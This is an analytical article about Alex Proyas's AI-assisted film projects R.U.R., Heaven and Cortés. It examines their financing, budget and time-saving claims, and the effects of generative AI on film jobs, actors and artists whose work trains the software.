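When Proyas announced the film in August 2023, he planned a six-week shoot that December and a release in early 2025. IF's *Alex Proyas readies another virtual production feature with ‘R.U.R.’* describes an unusual funding arrangement in which actors, producers and others working on the film were also investing in it and would share in any profit. Rialto would distribute it in Australia and New Zealand, but Proyas held back the rights everywhere else.

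Proyas gave up most of the usual pre-sales money in the hope of better deals later. He also wants film-makers in general to own their work because, he argues, streaming has reduced the residuals (payments when a finished work is shown or sold again) that many used to live on between projects.

In October 2023 Proyas also turned to crowdfunding, saying it would free him to make original films without studio interference. According to Subversive Rabbit's *RUR*, an enthusiastic blog post about the Indiegogo campaign, supporters could have their names in the credits, and he would film almost everything against green screen. It is unclear how much the campaign raised.

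The December shoot did not go ahead. In August 2024 the production announced Mallory Jansen as Helena, and World of Reel's *Alex Proyas to Direct Sci-Fi Film ‘R.U.R'* gave a new start date of 21 October. But by mid-October Sammy Allsop was rehearsing the part. Proyas does not appear to have explained the change publicly. Filming began on 28 October, with Lindsay Farris as the factory's general manager and Anthony LaPaglia and Richard Roxburgh in other roles.

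A year later, he told Bistak (2025), in *Alex Proyas Interview (Supanova 2025)*, that he aimed to release *R.U.R.* in mid-2026 but was still raising money to finish the visual effects. That date passed too, and in November 2026 GeekTyrant's *Alex Proyas Takes Over Directing AI-Enabled Historical Epic CORTÉS Starring Antonio Banderas* reported that the film was still in post-production. The *Upcoming Production Report* from Screen Australia, the government film agency, gives the same status but marks the entry as unverified.

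Filming on green screen may be part of the explanation. It let Proyas start before the digital sets were finished, but it left much of the expensive work until afterwards. A producer who had sold the rights in more territories in advance might have had the money ready by then.

### The claims about cost and time

In 2025 Proyas told Josh Taylor of *The Guardian* that he could make *R.U.R.* for a fraction of the US$100 million it would have cost at a traditional studio. Briefly's *Australian film-maker Alex Proyas*, which summarises the interview, gives no actual budget. His other projects suggest some possibilities:

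| Basis for the estimate | Cost of *R.U.R.* | Saving against $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| The announced budget of *Sister Darkness* | $35 million | $65 million |
| A quarter of the studio price, as he suggested for *Paradise Lost* | $25 million | $75 million |
| The unnamed virtual film, probably *Mercy Road* | $6–7 million | $93–94 million |

The lowest figure is the least likely, because a thriller set in a car is a poor guide to a musical set in a robot factory. The $100 million is also hypothetical. Proyas told Bistak that *R.U.R.* was "unpitchable to a Hollywood studio", so the expensive version he compares it with would probably never have been made.

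Technology may not account for the whole saving either. If the actors and crew accepted lower fees in return for a share of the film, part of the saving is pay they have postponed and may never receive.

The production also claims that AI tools and Dell computers cut the design of the film's environments from six months to eight weeks. This is believable for early design work. Proyas told Bistak that he sketches a setting by hand and increasingly uses AI to turn the sketch into a photographic image to show his crew. Turning a convincing image of a factory into a finished digital set that actors can move through still takes much more work.

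Research on the effects industry gives another reason for caution. *The limits of disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, draws on interviews with twelve effects workers and 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. It argues that debates about AI often overstate how far it replaces creative labour or produces the images that reach the screen. Dell also benefits from the claim about design time. In May 2025 Proyas appeared on *Filmmaking and Virtual Production*, a podcast presented by Dell and the chip company NVIDIA. The podcast promoted the same model of workstation that Beck recommends.

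*R.U.R.* has since lost far more time than any it saved in design. By November 2026 it was more than a year and a half behind its original release date. Once it comes out, audiences can judge whether it looks like a $100 million film. Checking what it cost will be harder, because that would require accounts that include the unpaid fees and the long post-production.

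## Generative AI in Sensoria, Heaven and Cortés

Proyas has mixed feelings about generative AI. In his short video "Are These the Dying Days of Human Art?" he asks what human creativity loses to AI imagery, and he told Bistak in October 2025 that the technology left him "morbidly depressed" on some days and excited on others. He is using it anyway, and he told Gray in April 2024 that he already had AI projects under way.

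Proyas announced *Sensoria* as a wholly AI-generated film, in which software makes the performers as well as the places. *Heaven* and *Cortés* are AI-assisted films, in which real actors perform and generative AI makes much of the world around them. He told Bistak that he would always work with human actors because they were "a value add", which is hard to reconcile with *Sensoria*. He is also attached to *The Hakim* and *The Midnight Shift*.

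A director can use generative software to produce finished pictures from a description, a sketch or a rough version of the shot. This can save a lot of the work of building a three-dimensional model of each setting, as artists do for virtual production. But unless artists also build a model for the software to follow, a doorway or a skyline may change from one shot to the next, and someone has to notice and correct it.

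### Heaven

In 2023 Proyas planned to shoot *Heaven* at his Sydney studio, with a listed budget of $5 million to $10 million, but he filmed *R.U.R.* first. *Heaven* is probably the film that IF described as "a sci-fi dark comedy set within an A.I. Metaverse" and expected to be his first feature since *Gods of Egypt*.

*Heaven* returned in April 2026 as a production of Ex Machina Studios, a new company in Los Angeles. World of Reel reported that Proyas would film there with human actors, that casting was under way, and that the company's own AI tools would help create the large settings. Film Stories' *I, Robot director Alex Proyas is making a new, ‘AI-enabled’ sci-fi film* repeats a description of it as a "dark satire" in the manner of *Brazil*, Terry Gilliam's 1985 comedy about a monstrous bureaucracy. The producers planned to seek pre-sales at the Cannes Film Festival in May, returning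 to the usual way of financing an independent film after *R.U.R.*

The two accounts of the film's budget don't agree. World of Reel reported that *Heaven* was formerly an $80 million to $100 million project, at least eight times the figure listed in 2023. The larger sum may belong to an older version of the film or be an estimate of what conventional effects would have cost. If the 2023 budget was realistic, Proyas had found a way to make the film for roughly a tenth of the studio price well before Ex Machina existed, so the company's AI can't account for the whole saving. If it was unrealistic, that may help explain why he didn't make the film then. Ex Machina promises only a "controlled" budget, which is too vague to compare with either figure.

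Geo.tv (2026) reported in June that Proyas was already using AI tools on *Heaven*. In November, GeekTyrant described it as a project he had been working on, with a release scheduled for 2027. Neither report makes clear whether he has finished filming the actors.

### Cortés

*Cortés* is a much larger project, and Proyas did not start it. The film begins in 1519, when the Spanish soldier Hernán Cortés leads an unauthorised expedition from Cuba to Mexico. There he meets Marina, an enslaved Indigenous woman whose gift for languages makes her essential to his campaign. She watches him turn from a rebel into a conqueror who believes he has a divine mission.

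The screenwriter Nicholas Kazan, an Oscar nominee for *Reversal of Fortune*, has been trying to get this story made for more than 30 years. An earlier attempt, *Conquistador*, also had Antonio Banderas as Cortés. GamesRadar's *Antonio Banderas conquers all* reported that the Brazilian director Andrucha Waddington would shoot it across Spain, Mexico and South America, but the film never appeared. In Utopai Studios' *Cortés*, Kazan says the story went unmade because it was always "too big, too expensive".

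Two companies are now financing *Cortés* together. Utopai Studios, based in California, grew out of Cybever, a start-up that made software for generating 3D worlds. According to World Screen's *AI Tech Startup Rebrands as Utopai Studios*, Cybever also had a method for turning previsualisation, the rough animation film-makers use to plan a scene, into finished video. *Cortés* was on the first list of projects under the new name, and buyers had already paid or committed to pay for it. When it announced the new name, Utopai Studios put revenue for its upcoming projects at $110 million.

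The producer Marco Weber, who had joined Utopai as co-chief executive, founded the other company, Ex Machina, in January 2026 with the film-maker Martin Weisz and Tom Ryan, co-founder of the streaming service Pluto TV. Its other projects include *Paradise Lost*, the subject of Proyas's cancelled 2012 film, which Roger Avary is now directing. Weber is producing *Cortés*, and when Proyas took the job, he credited his work with Weber's team on *Heaven*.

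Proyas is at least the third director the companies have named. Utopai Studios and its partners announced Weisz as director, and the sales company K5 International also lists him. The French director Paul Mignot had replaced him by the time Banderas joined the cast in October 2026. Filming began in Paris and Spain, and Proyas took over from Mignot about four weeks after the casting news, as Franklin (2026) reported in *Quick News*. The production gave no reason but told the press that Mignot would stay on in another capacity.

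In October, Utopai's chief executive, Cecilia Shen, had praised Mignot's clear point of view and said she wanted to let the film-makers make the film they had set out to make (Libertad Digital, *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico*, 2026). Mignot may have stepped aside willingly, but a company that changes directors during filming has the same basic power as the studios Proyas complained about. Proyas inherited a script, a star and probably some footage, and none of the announcements mentions who has final cut.

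The plans have changed in other ways too. Utopai Studios at first described two films of about 100 minutes each. The Film Catalogue, a listing for buyers, classes *Cortés* partly as animation and gives 2026 as the year of completion. Variety India's *Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling*, a sponsored article published while Mignot was still the director, promised a wide cinema release in 2027. Utopai's current page, which names Proyas, lists the release as "to be announced".

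### What the AI will do, and what the companies promise

The actors in *Cortés* perform on camera as usual, and the production then places them in generated settings. Piwoński (2026), in *Reżyser kultowego filmu science fiction, często porównywanego do Matrixa, wraca*, took this from Utopai's website and concluded that AI could make much of the Aztec empire, including its cities and landscapes, but noted that nobody had explained the method in detail. Utopai's PAI tool can help with visual design, planning scenes, keeping details consistent, generating video and editing. The sponsored article presents these as possible uses and doesn't specify which apply to *Cortés*.

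Ex Machina promises "real actors, human-authored narratives, and guild-aligned production practices", and claims to work closely with the American unions for actors (SAG-AFTRA), directors (the DGA) and writers (the WGA). According to Libertad Digital, both companies say they want to use AI without displacing artists. Banderas had not commented publicly on working with an AI studio when *Antonio Banderas becomes latest celebrity to team up with AI studio* (The News International, 2026) covered his casting.

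"Guild-aligned" could mean that a production has signed the unions' contracts or only that it follows similar rules. The promise also covers the people whose jobs AI-made settings threaten least. An actor still has to play Cortés, but generating Tenochtitlán with AI takes fewer set builders, local crew members and effects artists, and the three unions that Ex Machina names don't represent most of those workers.

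The announcements also leave out the budget, the share of the imagery that AI will generate, the number of effects artists on the film and the works used to train the software. Without the first three, outsiders can't tell whether AI has made *Cortés* affordable or the producers are making a smaller film.

### His argument that streaming broke the business

Proyas thinks people blame AI for damage that streaming has done. In a 2025 *Guardian* interview, summarised by Briefly, he said that the model for film-makers was broken "and it's not AI that's causing that". He argued that streaming has cut residuals and reduced budgets, and that AI could make films cheap enough for their makers to keep ownership.

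He is right about the timing, since film-makers were complaining about residuals from streaming before generative video was good enough to use in a feature. But streaming companies can use AI too. Netflix confirmed in July 2025 that it was using generative AI in its films and series, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. If a streaming service knows that a film cost a tenth as much to make, it may offer a tenth as much for it, which would leave the director no better off.

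Proyas's solution is for directors to own their films. A director who owns a cheap film can turn down a bad offer or sell the rights country by country. He planned to do this with *R.U.R.*, which is still unfinished. On *Cortés*, however, others provide the finance and the technology. Utopai describes its business as developing, financing, producing and distributing films, much as a Hollywood studio does.

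Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* raises another objection, which is that reliance on AI tools gives technology companies more power over film. It suggests that films critical of technology founders could struggle to get made. An independent director who owns a camera can keep using it whatever its manufacturer thinks, but if his film depends on one company's proprietary software, that company can raise the price or withdraw access. *Heaven* is a small point in Proyas's favour, because an AI company is backing what appears to be a satire about an artificial world.

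### How much money AI saves

Independent estimates of the savings are far lower than Proyas's. Morgan Stanley expected generative AI to cut costs by about 10% across the media industry and by as much as 30% in film and television, according to Roko's Basilisk. A 30% saving would bring an $80 million to $100 million version of *Heaven* down to between $56 million and $70 million. To reach the budget listed in 2023, Proyas would have to save around 90%.

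The bank estimated an average for companies that add AI to their existing methods, including dubbing and sound effects. A director who designs a whole film around generated settings might save more. For comparison, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that the animated feature *Critterz* had a budget of under £25 million and was planned to take nine months, against about five years for *Toy Story 4*. The *Critterz* figures were targets, and the firm's figure of $400 million for *Toy Story 4* is about double the usual estimate. Even without AI, a cheap cartoon about new characters would have cost much less than a Pixar sequel.

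Large savings would still help some films. The script for *Conquistador* had a star and a director but still went unmade. World of Reel reports a trend of directors, including Avary, Steven Soderbergh and Robert Rodriguez, using AI for personal projects they could not otherwise finance.

### Jobs

Visual effects are expensive mainly because many people spend months making them, so a very large saving on effects means less paid work on each film. Proyas told Bistak that crews would probably get smaller, but that cheaper films would mean more films, so employment across the industry could grow. He compared AI to digital cameras and computer editing, which also lowered costs and let more people make films.

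The weak point is the number of extra films this would require. If AI halves the crew on each film, the industry has to make twice as many films to employ the same number of people. With savings like those implied by the old and new budgets for *Heaven*, it might need to make about ten times as many. Proyas points to a "voracious appetite for content", but audiences have limited time, and streaming already offers more than they can watch.

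The new jobs would not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. According to a Duke University overview, AI is likely to affect workers throughout production, from screenwriters to technical crew, and to create more specialised jobs for people with AI skills. A modeller with 20 years' experience may not get one of these jobs, or may get one at lower pay.

So far there is little evidence that AI alone has caused a collapse in effects work, which fits the caution of Narayan and colleagues. But if a film still needs most of its effects workers, Proyas is unlikely to get the enormous savings he hopes for.

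His remarks on the subject are not entirely consistent. In 2024 he told Gray that if Marvel used AI it would be taking people's work away and "should be severely punished", but that independent film-makers could use it to make films that would not otherwise exist. In October 2025 he told Bistak that studios, not he, would decide the size of crews. In June 2026, according to a paraphrase by Geo.tv, he said that AI should not replace writers, actors, directors or other film workers, but admitted that some companies might use it to save money.

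Proyas's best answer on job losses is his distinction between Marvel and independents, because nobody loses a job on a film that was never going to be made. *Cortés* fits this description fairly well after three decades of failed attempts, although Utopai, with a reported valuation of $1 billion, is not a typical independent. But the method won't be limited to the films that need it. If *Cortés* looks convincing, a studio that could afford a full effects crew will have a good reason to hire a smaller one next time.

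### Human actors

Proyas is more committed to actors than some other directors. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, plans to make *Three Guns at Dawn* with AI-generated characters in place of well-known actors. When asked about the lost work, he replied, "Those jobs are gone, babe", according to The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’* (2026). Proyas said in June that people would remain at the heart of *Heaven*, and warned that films would get worse if filmmakers left all the creative work to AI.

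Keeping actors also has practical advantages. Banderas's name helps sell *Cortés* to distributors. In May 2026, the Academy decided that only human performances and human-written scripts can qualify for Oscars, according to a feature published by Goldsmiths, a London university. That rules out the performances in a wholly AI-generated film like *Sensoria*, but *Heaven* and *Cortés* could meet the conditions.

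Unions objected strongly to AI performers in autumn 2025, when the company Particle6 promoted an AI-generated character called Tilly Norwood as an actress. USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood* (2025) reports SAG-AFTRA's complaint that the character had no human experience or emotion to draw on. More broadly, unions objected that developers train such characters on the work of real performers without getting their consent or paying them.

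### Plagiarism and training

That grievance applies to generated cities as much as to generated actors, and Proyas's defence is least convincing here. "You don't need AI to be a plagiarist!" he told Gray, adding that people had plagiarised him many times. He told Bistak that the answer was to be "an ethical artist". His own images start from hand-drawn sketches, and he told Gray that his team takes measures to avoid stealing ideas.

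These precautions can stop him from copying a recognisable design, but they don't deal with how the software learned to make images. Developers train generative models on huge numbers of existing works. When Proyas feeds in a sketch, the composition is his, but the model fills in the stone, light and texture using what it learned from other people's pictures. Artists can object that the developer took their work without permission even if nothing in the finished shot resembles it. *Avatar* director James Cameron described the process as all of human art and experience "put into a blender", as quoted in *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

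Generative AI software can be trained on millions of images and then produce new ones for thousands of customers at once, so it can compete with the same artists whose work trained it. Proyas could reply that human artists also learn from other people's work without paying for it. He grew up on Kubrick's films, and *Dark City* draws heavily on older films. But no human can learn and produce work at that scale. Mozilla Foundation's *Hollywood Creatives Call for AI Redesign* (2025) presented a report in which 91 people from film, music, technology and other fields complained that companies often build AI without consulting those whose livelihoods it threatens.

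Some film-makers reject generative AI. Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*, said he would probably make it disappear forever if he could, and called its spread a sign of "cultural and economic rot", according to The Express Tribune's *'Backrooms' director Kane Parsons says AI 'defeats the purpose' of filmmaking* (2026). Proyas had told Bistak that young film-makers would be foolish to ignore AI. Parsons has started a career without it, though with the backing of A24, an established film company, which most directors his age can't expect.

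Proyas accepts that governments have to regulate AI. A law requiring developers to get permission for training material and pay for it would do more for artists than the good intentions of individual directors. It could also make the software more expensive and reduce the savings that *Heaven* and *Cortés* depend on.
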